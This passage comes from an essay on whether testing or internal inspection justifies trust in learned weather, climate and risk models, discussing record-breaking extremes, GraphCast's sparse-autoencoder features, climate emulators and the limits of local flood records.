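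An explanation that suits a clinician may be a poor one for an auditor. He and colleagues made their insulin explanations more acceptable to doctors by adding constraints from medical knowledge, such as a rule against showing a fall in blood sugar as a reason to raise the dose. Experts then judged 74.3% of the items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the model. If the model raised the dose when blood sugar fell, the constrained explanation would tend to hide it. The same technique could have hidden the asthma pattern in the pneumonia network from the people who needed to see it.

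Regulators who want explanations to protect patients from a model's errors should therefore ask for evidence from trials with the people who will use the explanations. These trials should compare predictions shown with and without the explanation, which the Swedish mammography trial did not do, and include enough wrong predictions to measure how often users catch them. Users should have no more time than they have at work.

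## Can past forecast scores vouch for record-breaking weather?

People most need a good forecast when the weather is about to go beyond anything on record, but a model's past scores come almost entirely from days when the weather stayed within the record. This problem arises even though weather forecasting ought to suit people who think tested reliability is enough. Forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they can test a new model on decades of past weather from the whole planet.

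### How learned weather models work

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and uses equations to calculate, in small time steps, how air, heat and moisture will move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the model that researchers usually treat as the benchmark. Its HRES forecast is a single high-resolution run, and its ensemble consists of 50 runs that start from slightly different conditions.

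A learned weather model has none of these equations. Its developers fit a neural network to past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. It then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* that such a network can exploit any relationship in the data, including ones that meteorologists have not discovered.

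Learned weather models outperform numerical ones on standard scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later Google model that produces an ensemble, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model's temperature forecasts are wrong by 1 degree in 99% of cases and by 6 degrees in the rest. Its root mean square error is

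√(0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 6²) ≈ 1.16.

A rival that is wrong by 1.2 degrees every time scores 1.2, so the first model ranks higher. But if the 1% of cases are the dangerous heatwaves, the first model's error is five times its rival's when accuracy matters most. Squaring the errors doesn't change the ranking, because too few of them are large.

Real scores can hide differences in the same way. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast with FourCastNet 3, another learned ensemble. The two were almost level worldwide, but GenCast was several per cent better around tropical cyclones, which the researchers note cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global simulations.

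Root mean square error can also reward a blurred forecast. If a model predicts a strong storm slightly too far east, it is penalized both where it put the storm and where the storm occurred. Predicting a weaker, more spread-out storm reduces both penalties, but the resulting forecast is a poor basis for a warning.

### The record-breaking weather of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) scored models on records alone, because average scores can hide how well models predict them. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period of most of the models. An August 2020 temperature counted as a heat record if it exceeded every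 August temperature for that cell in those 39 years.

This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. The heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the year's combinations of place and time. A model that was off by 6 degrees on every heat record and 1 degree everywhere else would have an overall root mean square error of about 1.02 degrees, so its large errors on the records would barely affect its score.

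Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast and two other learned models from 2023, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which was built by a team in Shanghai. Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The researchers found the same pattern for 2018.

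The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to physics, because equations of motion still apply when the temperature passes a historical maximum, whereas a network trained only on past weather has no comparable constraint.

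Scoring forecasts only when a record was broken creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A model that predicted record heat every day would score well, because its false alarms would never count. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured both the share of actual records that each model predicted and the share of its predicted records that came true. HRES offered the better trade-off between the two. The researchers also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast only in cases where both had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though far fewer cases qualified.

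The counts overstate the independent evidence, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. Erich Fischer, one of the study's authors, called it a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). An outside researcher told Tandon that the study's learned models were already an "older generation".

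### Whether the comparison was fair

Even a flawless forecast can produce errors that grow with the margin, so that pattern alone doesn't establish a cap. Suppose the best information available implies an average temperature of 38°C, with a few degrees of variation that nobody can predict. The single number that minimizes expected squared error is 38°C. That forecast is 2 degrees too low on days that reach 40°C and 4 degrees too low on days that reach 42°C.

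The learned models in the study produce roughly this kind of average because training on squared error favors it. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which may be more extreme than the average. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that growing errors don't prove a model can't extrapolate. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also object to comparing an average with a single run.

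Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The learned models were furthest behind at short lead times, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow and averaging them should do little harm.

Another explanation is the choice of reference data. Nobody has measured the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues scored the standard learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts. This is common practice, and HRES also outperformed the operational learned models when both were scored against the operational analysis. But Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and found that the ranking for heat and cold depended on the reference. The learned models had smaller errors on ERA5's records when scored against ERA5,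 and HRES had smaller errors when scored against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES kept its advantage on observed records with either reference.

The wind result is therefore the more secure part of Zhang and colleagues' study. The argument about averages is only partly reassuring to anyone who issues warnings, because a weather service that relied on GraphCast's single number would have expected too little heat before many of these records, whether the cause was poor extrapolation or averaging.

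### Newer models on heat, wind and cyclones

Newer learned models produce ensembles, so they can give a record a 20% chance even if their average forecast falls short of it. Wessel and colleagues tested an operational version of GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, the two models scored 21% and 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble.

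Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share to 9–16% without a neural network, but the corrected probabilities still had worse Brier scores than those of the learned models. The learned ensembles also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the stations' heat records were hotter than every run of either learned model.

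The choice of reference dataset affected the results here too. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818, but they shared only 317,268. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, ECMWF's ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with a score that covers both the chance of a record and its severity. Two days ahead, all four scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's ensemble on record heat. The lead grew to 55–62% for temperatures that passed the record by at least two standard deviations, based on how much that month's maximum varies from year to year. On wind records, three of the models scored better than ECMWF's ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

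The result for extreme heat does not prove that learned models extrapolate well, because the score covers every case, including the vast majority in which no such heat occurred. ECMWF's ensemble predicted these extreme records about eight times too often, perhaps partly because its climate differs slightly from ERA5's. The learned models therefore gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases that passed the threshold, WeatherNext 2 had an 18% larger error than ECMWF's ensemble, but that is too few cases to show which model would better predict the next extraordinary heatwave.

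Whether fewer false alarms make up for larger errors depends on the user. Messori and colleagues describe a cost analysis in which HRES was more valuable to people who could protect themselves cheaply, because it caught more extremes. ECMWF's learned model suited people for whom protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms.

Learned models are better at predicting a cyclone's path than its strength. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 gave better location forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. Messori and colleagues found a similar split in their review of 73 papers.

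### New to one place or new everywhere

A more direct test of extrapolation is to remove the strongest events from the training data. In 2025, Sun and colleagues did this with tropical cyclones. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) write in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* that the resulting model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class. Zhang and colleagues add that the model, an early version of FourCastNet, improved substantially when its training data included such storms.

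Messori and colleagues report that a learned model predicted the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest amount for the region in the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who identify the model as GraphCast, suggest that it succeeded because the event resembled past extremes in other regions.

These results are compatible if a learned model can apply a pattern from one part of the world to another but can't produce a storm stronger than any in its training data. It is hard to tell from a local record which of these a forecast requires. A record April temperature in one town may be ordinary in a warmer region, so the model may have trained on many similar examples. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. A score averaged over local records therefore mixes cases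 where the model can use patterns from other regions with cases where it can't, and is weak evidence of how well it handles the second group.

Tsao and colleagues found some evidence that learned models can produce storms more extreme than those in their training data. They built a generator of rainstorms for southeast Texas and excluded the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training. For a typical excluded storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. But the researchers had set the generator to produce extreme storms. This was easier than forecasting, because a forecasting model must predict whether a storm will be extreme.

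### GraphCast's internal features

Past scores would matter less if forecasters could see whether a model was relying on a pattern that would still hold in an unprecedented storm. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues called interpretation "equally important as verification".

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude, to the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers. GraphCast calculates on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, and the autoencoder represented the activity at each point with 32 of 4,096 possible features.

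One feature located tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Two other features followed the yearly growth and retreat of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they showed only a correlation for sea ice, and any feature that follows the seasons would match it to some degree.

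They had stronger evidence for the cyclone feature because they altered it and watched the forecast change. In a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, raising the feature made the storm stronger and lowering it made the storm weaker, while Ida followed roughly the same path and still decayed over land. With moderate changes, the wind and pressure also stayed in the balance that physics requires around a cyclone, but raising the feature by 50% made the storm grow unrealistically.

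An auditor can't assume that another autoencoder would produce the same feature. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points. Each had a few features related to a cyclone's position and pressure, but the features and their rankings varied. The best position feature had a typical F1 score of 0.51 in one autoencoder and 0.35 in another.

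Some important features may have no physical meaning. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) studied features tied to particular points on GraphCast's mesh, which stay active at the same points even when researchers rotate the whole atmosphere east or west. Removing one of them raised GraphCast's two-day error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather, by 19%. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but followed the land had almost no effect. Many of the other mesh features mattered less, but even one is a problem for an auditor who wants to approve a model because its recognisable features look like sound meteorology.

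### Turning up the storm features

GraphCast tends to forecast rapidly strengthening cyclones as too weak. Gu and Last tried to correct this in seven storms using two features, one associated with convection (rising warm, moist air) and the other with vorticity (the air's spin near the surface). Resetting the convection feature to its normal level for calm weather removed a median of 2.5 hPa from the forecast fall in central pressure, and resetting the vorticity feature removed 3.0 hPa. A smaller fall means a weaker storm. Resetting three comparison features removed less than 0.1 hPa, but those features were barely active inside the storms, so resetting them could hardly have made much difference.

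Gu and Last then amplified the convection feature at several strengths. The best strength for each storm reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%. A forecaster could not have used those strengths, because the best one is known only after the storm is over. Gu and Last therefore also chose each storm's strength using only the other six storms. They compared the results with a simple bias correction, which adds the average error from the other six storms to the forecast pressure.

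| Forecast | Median error in central pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, unmodified | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified, strength chosen on other storms | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified, strength chosen on other storms | 2.5 |
| Simple bias correction | 2.3 |

Amplifying the convection feature did worse than leaving the forecast alone. For Typhoon Haishen, it raised the error from 4.9 to 12.9 hPa. The vorticity feature did much better and beat the bias correction on three of the seven storms. It also has an advantage the table doesn't show, because it changes the whole forecast storm, while the bias correction changes only one number.

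Even the vorticity result needs a harder test. Gu and Last chose all seven storms because they strengthened rapidly, so almost any method that deepened storms by a moderate amount would have looked good. A forecaster also needs to know what the method does to storms that stay weak. The errors are measured against ERA5, in which these storms' minimum pressures are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a forecast could match ERA5 exactly and still badly underestimate the real storm.

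Meteorologists had already compared GraphCast's forecasts with observations and found that it predicts cyclones that are too weak. Gu and Last showed that a feature inside the model can influence this fault, a result that could help developers repair it. They did not use the model's features to find a fault that tests had missed.

### Harder tests or internal inspection

Harder tests have revealed more so far. Scoring record-breaking events separately exposed a weakness that the overall averages had hidden, and withholding strong cyclones from training exposed another. These tests work best when researchers set the thresholds in advance, count missed records and false alarms separately, and check results against weather stations and more than one reconstruction. Developers could also retrain each new model without the strongest events and then test it on them, although this would be expensive.

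Tests against past observations cannot include a storm stronger than any yet observed. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing with simulated extremes from climate models, which can produce heatwaves and storms that have not happened. But passing such a test would show only that a learned model agrees with the simulation, which may be wrong about these extremes.

Inspection would be most useful for these unobserved events, but nobody has shown that it can predict when a model will fail on them. Sun and colleagues' method suggests a way to find out. Researchers could train a dozen models, leaving the strongest cyclones out of the training data for half of them, and adjust the training until all twelve scored about the same on ordinary weather and weaker storms. One team of auditors would get the models' internal activity on those weaker storms, and another would get only the forecasts. Each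 team would then predict which models would fail on Category 5 storms. If the team with access to the internals did clearly better, and did so again with newly trained autoencoders, inspection would have predicted failures that the ordinary tests missed.

A cheaper trial could run alongside daily forecasting. Before each cyclone developed, auditors would use the model's features to estimate the error in its forecast. Their estimates would have to be more accurate than those based on the spread of the ensemble, the model's past errors and how unusual the starting weather was. Until a trial like this succeeds, weather services have more reason to pay for harder tests, and to keep running physics-based models alongside learned ones, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

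## What supports trust in a climate projection that cannot yet be checked?

A weather forecast can be checked within days, but a climate projection for 2080 can't be checked before councils have to decide how high to build their sea walls. The projection may also concern an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide than any instrument has measured. Testing the model on past records doesn't solve this problem, because no decade on record has been as warm as the projected climate.

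A climate projection also differs from a weather forecast, which depends mostly on the current state of the atmosphere. Bracco, Brajart and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate*, call climate prediction a boundary value problem, in which the biggest uncertainty is how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice distribute energy from the sun. The result is a set of statistics, such as how often Madrid will pass 40°C around 2080 if emissions follow a certain path. Observing a single summer then will not show whether the projection was right.

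### Why a good fit to the past is weak evidence

Physics-based climate models, like weather models, solve equations of motion on a grid. Clouds and many other processes are smaller than a grid cell, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas called parameterisations. Irrgang, Boers and colleagues (2021), in *Will Artificial Intelligence supersede Earth System and Climate Models?*, point out that modellers often tune the formulas' adjustable numbers by hand, and can judge the result only against sparse observations going back at most 170 years. A model may therefore match past observations partly because modellers tuned it to match them.

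Errors can also cancel. Suppose that in one model greenhouse gases have warmed the world by 1.5 degrees and air pollution, which reflects sunlight, has cooled it by 0.5. In a second model the figures are 2 degrees and 1 degree. Both models match an observed warming of 1 degree. If the greenhouse warming then doubles and the pollution disappears, the first model gives 3 degrees of warming and the second gives 4.

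A learned model can also match the past by memorising it. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, tested climate emulators, which are learned models that simulate the atmosphere for decades using a small fraction of the usual computation. One of them, Nvidia's cBottle-1.3, seemed to reproduce a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. Its winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the real winds from 1980 to 2014, when its training data ended, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. The emulator generates each sample independently, with the date and sea temperatures as inputs, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. It had apparently learned which winds accompanied which pattern of sea temperatures, and this stopped working once the patterns were new.

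### Three kinds of understanding

O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of understanding that scientists may have of a model. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model did on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing which inputs go with which outputs and whether those relationships make sense. Component-level understanding is knowing which part of the model caused a success or a failure.

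Attribution methods provide the second kind. In one study that O'Loughlin and colleagues describe, a network added local detail to coarse climate data. Saliency maps showed that it predicted temperatures near the ground in North America mostly from air temperatures at several heights. That is plausible, but the maps don't show how the network combines those temperatures or whether the combination will still work in a warmer atmosphere. Better benchmarks for explanation methods would not fill this gap, because they too mostly compare inputs with outputs.

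O'Loughlin and colleagues think that component-level understanding is a stronger basis for trust and that much of the credibility of physics-based models comes from it. They do not claim it is always the most valuable kind of understanding. A statistical relationship that holds up under many tests may be more valuable than knowing what one part does.

### A fault in the clouds

Their main example dates from 1995, when Gleckler and colleagues compared atmospheric models that took sea temperatures as given. These models did not simulate ocean currents, but researchers could work out how much heat the ocean would have to carry to balance the heat passing through its surface. In the Southern Hemisphere, part of that heat appeared to flow north towards the equator, when it should flow south towards the pole.

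The researchers suspected that clouds were the cause, because models were already known to differ in how much sunlight their clouds reflect and how much heat they trap. When the researchers replaced the models' figures for these effects with observations and repeated the calculation with the rest of the output unchanged, the heat now flowed towards the pole.

This was more than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and the error went away, and physics explains why clouds would affect the heat entering the sea. Finding which part of the cloud formulas was wrong took further work. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say whether changes in clouds would add to warming or reduce it. Modellers then improved how they represented the turbulent air beneath low clouds, and by 2021 the panel had high confidence that changes in clouds would add to warming.

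A later case is closer to the problem of projecting 2080. An American model, CESM2, warmed too much in response to carbon dioxide, but standard simulations had not exposed the fault. Researchers discovered it when they simulated the last ice age, far outside the modern record, and the model became unstable. The model behaved normally when they went back to an older formula for cloud droplets and ice, and they found that someone had specified the wrong particle concentrations. They could repair the fault because they knew how the model's parts worked.

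### Learned models with parts that people can follow

O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that developers can build learned models with the same advantage. Beucler and colleagues trained three neural networks to imitate convection on a simulated ocean-covered planet. The first had no physics built in. Training penalized the second whenever it broke a conservation law. The third had extra layers that forced energy and water to balance exactly. In a simplified example, if 100 units of energy enter a column of air and the network's other outputs account for 70, such a layer sets the last output to 30.

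The network without physics was the most accurate in a climate like its training data, but the other two were more accurate in a climate 4 degrees warmer. It also created or destroyed energy and water. The reported violations correspond to a typical imbalance of very roughly 20 watts per square metre in the familiar climate and 550 in the warmer one. For comparison, doubling carbon dioxide traps only about 4 watts per square metre. In the network with the extra layers, the imbalance was practically zero in both climates.

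The penalised network also did well in the warmer climate, so the result doesn't show that a special layer is necessary for accuracy. The layer does guarantee conservation in any climate, and researchers know which part of the network provides that guarantee. But it covers only the totals, so a network can conserve water perfectly and still put the rain in the wrong place.

A second example is an early learned weather model that became unstable when researchers ran it for more than about ten days. It used Fourier transforms, which break a map into repeating waves and treat opposite edges of the map as if they joined. The eastern and western edges do join, but the top and bottom edges are the two poles, which don't. Bonev and colleagues replaced these waves with spherical harmonics, the equivalent patterns for a sphere, and the new model ran stably for up to a year. An attribution map would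 have been little help, since the fault lay in the geometry and not in any particular input.

### When a good part breaks the whole

A learned convection scheme that predicts well on its own can fail inside a climate model. Developers train the scheme to predict how much a column of air will warm and dry, and they score it on columns from real or simulated data. Inside a climate model, the scheme's output changes the air it receives as input at the next step, so a small error can grow until the simulation crashes. Irrgang and colleagues report that such schemes can badly damage a climate model's stability, and that the type of learned model seems to be crucial.

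In 2020 Noah Brenowitz and colleagues worked out why some neural networks crashed the climate model. They connected a simplified version of each network to basic equations for waves in the atmosphere and calculated which waves would grow. Networks crashed the model if they amplified fast-moving waves, but not if they amplified only stationary ones. A version given no information about the upper atmosphere ran stably.

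This diagnosis doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds of understanding, because the fault arose from the way the network and the equations for air flow affected each other. The network had scored well and the equations work with other schemes, so neither was at fault alone. O'Loughlin and colleagues allow that scientists may need a further kind of understanding for interactions between parts, and this case is a good reason to add one.

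### Emulators in a warmer world

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned climate models from six groups on the same experiments. The models trained on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2014. Researchers then ran them with observed sea temperatures and sea ice up to 2024, and again with every sea temperature raised by 2 or 4 degrees. Carbon dioxide was not an input, because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and learn when past events such as El Niños happened.

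Most of the emulators matched the average past climate more closely than the physics-based model in the comparison, but unlike that model, they had been trained on the record of that climate. Their results differed from one another when the seas were made warmer. In a physics-based model, land then warms more than the sea. Google's NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to this. Two versions of ArchesWeather warmed, but without the extra warming over land. The other three, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, implausibly cooled the land.

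NeuralGCM solves physical equations for large-scale air flow and uses a network only for smaller processes, which may explain its success. DLESyM's result is harder to interpret because the model fills in values over land from nearby sea temperatures, so the experiment also directly warmed its land inputs. ACE2.1-ERA5 uses a spherical transform of the kind that Bonev and colleagues introduced, which evidently did not prevent this different fault.

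Ordinary testing gave some warning of these failures, because the three models that cooled the land had also underestimated the warming of 2015 to 2024, a decade outside their training data. But the ArchesWeather models captured that decade's warming quite well and still missed the contrast between land and sea.

An emulator can also produce the right trend for the wrong reason. Baxter and colleagues tested ACE2-ERA5, an older model that does use carbon dioxide, and found that it reproduced the land warming since 1981. When they held carbon dioxide fixed and let the seas warm as observed, the land warming disappeared. In a similar experiment, physics-based models keep about two-thirds of the warming, because warmer seas heat the land. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together throughout the training data, so the network could fit the record without separating their effects. The mistake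 would matter in a scenario where emissions stop and carbon dioxide falls while the seas stay warm.

In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) largely fixed this problem for emulators trained on a physics-based model's output. They ran nine five-year simulations and added them to the training data. In these simulations, the seas warmed by 1 degree a year while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. Earlier versions of the emulator had cooled the land when the seas were 4 degrees warmer. The new version reproduced the physics-based model's temperature response in that experiment with a typical error of 0.22 degrees, although it had not been trained on it.

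They also tested a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In the physics-based model, the upper atmosphere took about 60 days to cool. An earlier emulator cooled it in less than 15 days and cut global rainfall by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times too much. Clark and colleagues traced the fall in rain to a physical constraint, a correction meant to keep the water budget balanced. The emulator had wrongly added a great deal of moisture to the air, and the correction removed rain to make the totals agree, which moved the error from moisture to rainfall.

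The new emulator matched both responses well. When trained on the varied simulations, it roughly conserved energy even without a constraint requiring it to. In this case, more varied training data helped more than the extra physics. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) tests another approach, which hides some inputs during training so that the network can't depend on any single one. This also improved results on unfamiliar climates when combined with another change to the data.

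However, the emulator was built to imitate a single physics-based model with a simplified ocean, so it would reproduce that model's mistakes. It also failed once in a way nobody has explained. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the upper atmosphere changed abruptly in year 506, and the simulated world then warmed by 1.6 degrees in about eight years.

### Understanding, purpose and reliability

Some philosophers and scientists think climate science has purposes beyond prediction. Knüsel and Baumberger judge models partly by whether they help people understand the climate. To do this, a model must represent the relevant processes accurately, and people must be able to grasp how it behaves. They think a machine-learning model can meet this standard if scientists can vary it and roughly anticipate the results. Jebeile, Lam and Räz think that understanding comes in degrees and that machine learning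 is not a complete break from older statistical methods. One of their criteria is whether scientists can tell where a model stops being valid, which is what someone using a projection for 2080 most needs to know.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, say that scientists may accept a less accurate model if it reveals a general mechanism. They cite Kepler's elliptical orbits as less accurate than Ptolemy's system, which seems to be wrong, since Kepler's tables predicted the planets better than earlier ones did. Copernicus's system would have been a better example, because it was simpler in conception but not clearly more accurate than Ptolemy's. Unlike a scientist looking for a mechanism, a city choosing the size of its drains has little reason to accept a worse estimate of rainfall for a better theory.

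The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true or good in general. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They trained an emulator on 100 years of output from a fairly simple climate model, then used it to estimate how often severe heatwaves occur in France and the American Midwest. On its own, the emulator was wrong even about heatwaves that occur about once a decade.

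The same emulator was very useful for steering the climate model. The researchers ran 400 simulations at once and used the emulator to forecast which were heading for a heatwave. They duplicated the promising ones, stopped others and corrected the probabilities for this selection. The resulting estimates were accurate for heatwaves that occur once in tens of thousands of years, and took as little as a hundredth of the usual computing time. A poor forecast from the emulator mostly wasted computing time, because the climate model still produced every heatwave. The method can't show whether the climate model is right about the real world.

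Someone who accepts Durán's computational reliabilism can cite Clark and colleagues' emulator, which passed difficult and varied tests without anyone having to explain what its millions of weights do. Those tests are a good reason to trust the emulator to imitate the physics-based model in similar experiments, where researchers can always run both and compare, but they are a weaker reason to trust either model about 2080, because nobody can yet compare its projections with the actual climate. Trusting the physics-based model's projections takes some understanding as well as tests, including the knowledge that energy will still be conserved then and that carbon dioxide will still absorb heat.

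### Physics-based models are only partly understood

One objection is that this gives physics-based models too much credit. Philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg argue that the modularity of these models is fuzzy, because a model's behaviour comes from how its parts interact and is not the sum of what each part does separately. Modellers can know every formula and still be unable to say why the whole model projects as much warming as it does. Better models haven't removed the uncertainty either. Irrgang and colleagues report that the likely range for the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide widened from 2.1–4.7°C in one generation of models to 1.8–5.6°C in the next.

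These models also make large errors despite their physics. Baxter and colleagues found that the models overestimate recent warming high above the tropics by almost a factor of two, and that every model they tested, learned or physics-based, underestimated the strength of a pattern of change in summer winds over Europe.

O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that component-level understanding is incomplete but argue that it is still useful. This seems right, since nobody needed a full account of CESM2 to find the faulty cloud formula. Developers shouldn't have to explain everything about a learned model before anyone may use it, because no climate model would meet that standard. Researchers can also compare projections that physics-based models made decades ago with the warming that followed, and new emulators have no such record. But agreement among physics-based models is weaker evidence than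 it looks, because many share formulas and code and may share mistakes.

### What planners should require

Suppose a city replacing its storm drains needs to know how heavy a once-in-50-years hour of rain will be in the 2060s. An emulator's developers should show that it reproduces that quantity for that region, because accuracy on global average temperature is weak evidence of accuracy on extreme hourly rain. They should also state how large an error in the rainfall estimate would change the size of the pipes.

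The emulator should then match physics-based simulations that it did not train on, including some with warmer seas and some where carbon dioxide and sea temperature change separately. Developers should retrain the emulator several times and test each version, in case one passed by luck. They should use several physics-based models that treat clouds and convection differently, because an emulator trained on one model inherits that model's faults.

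Real-world evidence should include recent years not used for training or tuning and, where possible, climates from the distant past. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes an ocean emulator that reproduced regional features of the ocean's response to mid-Holocene conditions, about 6,000 years ago. The researchers chose that period partly because it is less extreme than a strong warming scenario, so success there doesn't establish that the emulator would work in a much hotter world.

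Finally, someone should be able to explain the projected change in rainfall. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius it warms, so a projected increase near that rate has a known cause. If the emulator projects three times that increase, or a decrease, its developers should trace the result to a change in winds or storms and check that physics-based models can produce it. If they can't, the city should treat the figure as a hypothesis.

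The emulators in Henn and colleagues' comparison don't yet meet this standard for use on their own in a much warmer climate. An emulator like Clark and colleagues' could be useful for a narrower job, such as filling in scenarios between those a physics-based model has simulated, once tests had covered the rainfall the city cares about. If several physics-based models projected 20% to 50% more rain and an emulator trained only on past weather projected 5%, the city would have no good reason to buy the smaller pipes. It could build for the lower part of the physics-based range and leave room to add capacity later.

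## Can public-risk models be judged without outcomes to test them on?

A public-risk model estimates how likely a flood, wildfire, hurricane or earthquake is to strike a place, or how much damage it would do. Governments use these models for warnings and building rules, and insurers use them to set premiums. Most of them estimate today's danger, but severe events are so rare in any one place that the local record is usually too short to confirm or refute an estimate.

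### What a local record can show

Suppose a model gives a town a 1% chance of a severe flood each year, which engineers call a 1-in-100-year flood. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

Under the model's estimate, the town has a 74% chance of going 30 years without a flood. If the true risk were twice as high, that chance would still be 55%. Thirty years without a flood are only about 1.4 times as likely under the model's estimate as under double the risk, so they barely help to choose between the two.

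Pooling records from many towns makes a risk estimate much easier to test. Among 1,000 towns, we would expect about 300 floods in 30 years if each town's annual risk were 1%, and about 600 if it were 2%. If the floods were independent, chance would rarely move the first total by more than about 35, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

But one storm can flood many towns. If every storm flooded 50 towns, 300 floods would come from only six storms, and by chance there could easily have been three or nine. Nine storms would be compatible with either risk. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, similarly warn that many flood-mapping papers tested on the same flood do not amount to tests on many floods. They reviewed 137 studies of floods, fires and other hazards. Of these, 48 split the data at random for their main result,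 which can put parts of one flood in both the training and the test data. Only 31 held out whole events, and 25 held out whole regions.

Pooling also tests only the average. If half the towns had a true risk of 0.2% and the other half 1.8%, an estimate of 1% would match the total but be wrong for every town. Researchers could find the error by grouping towns by something the model ignores, such as the age of their drains, but they would have to think of that factor first. They must also assume that the next 30 years will resemble the past 30, though new building upstream or a warmer climate may make that assumption false.

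### An aftershock network and a much simpler rival

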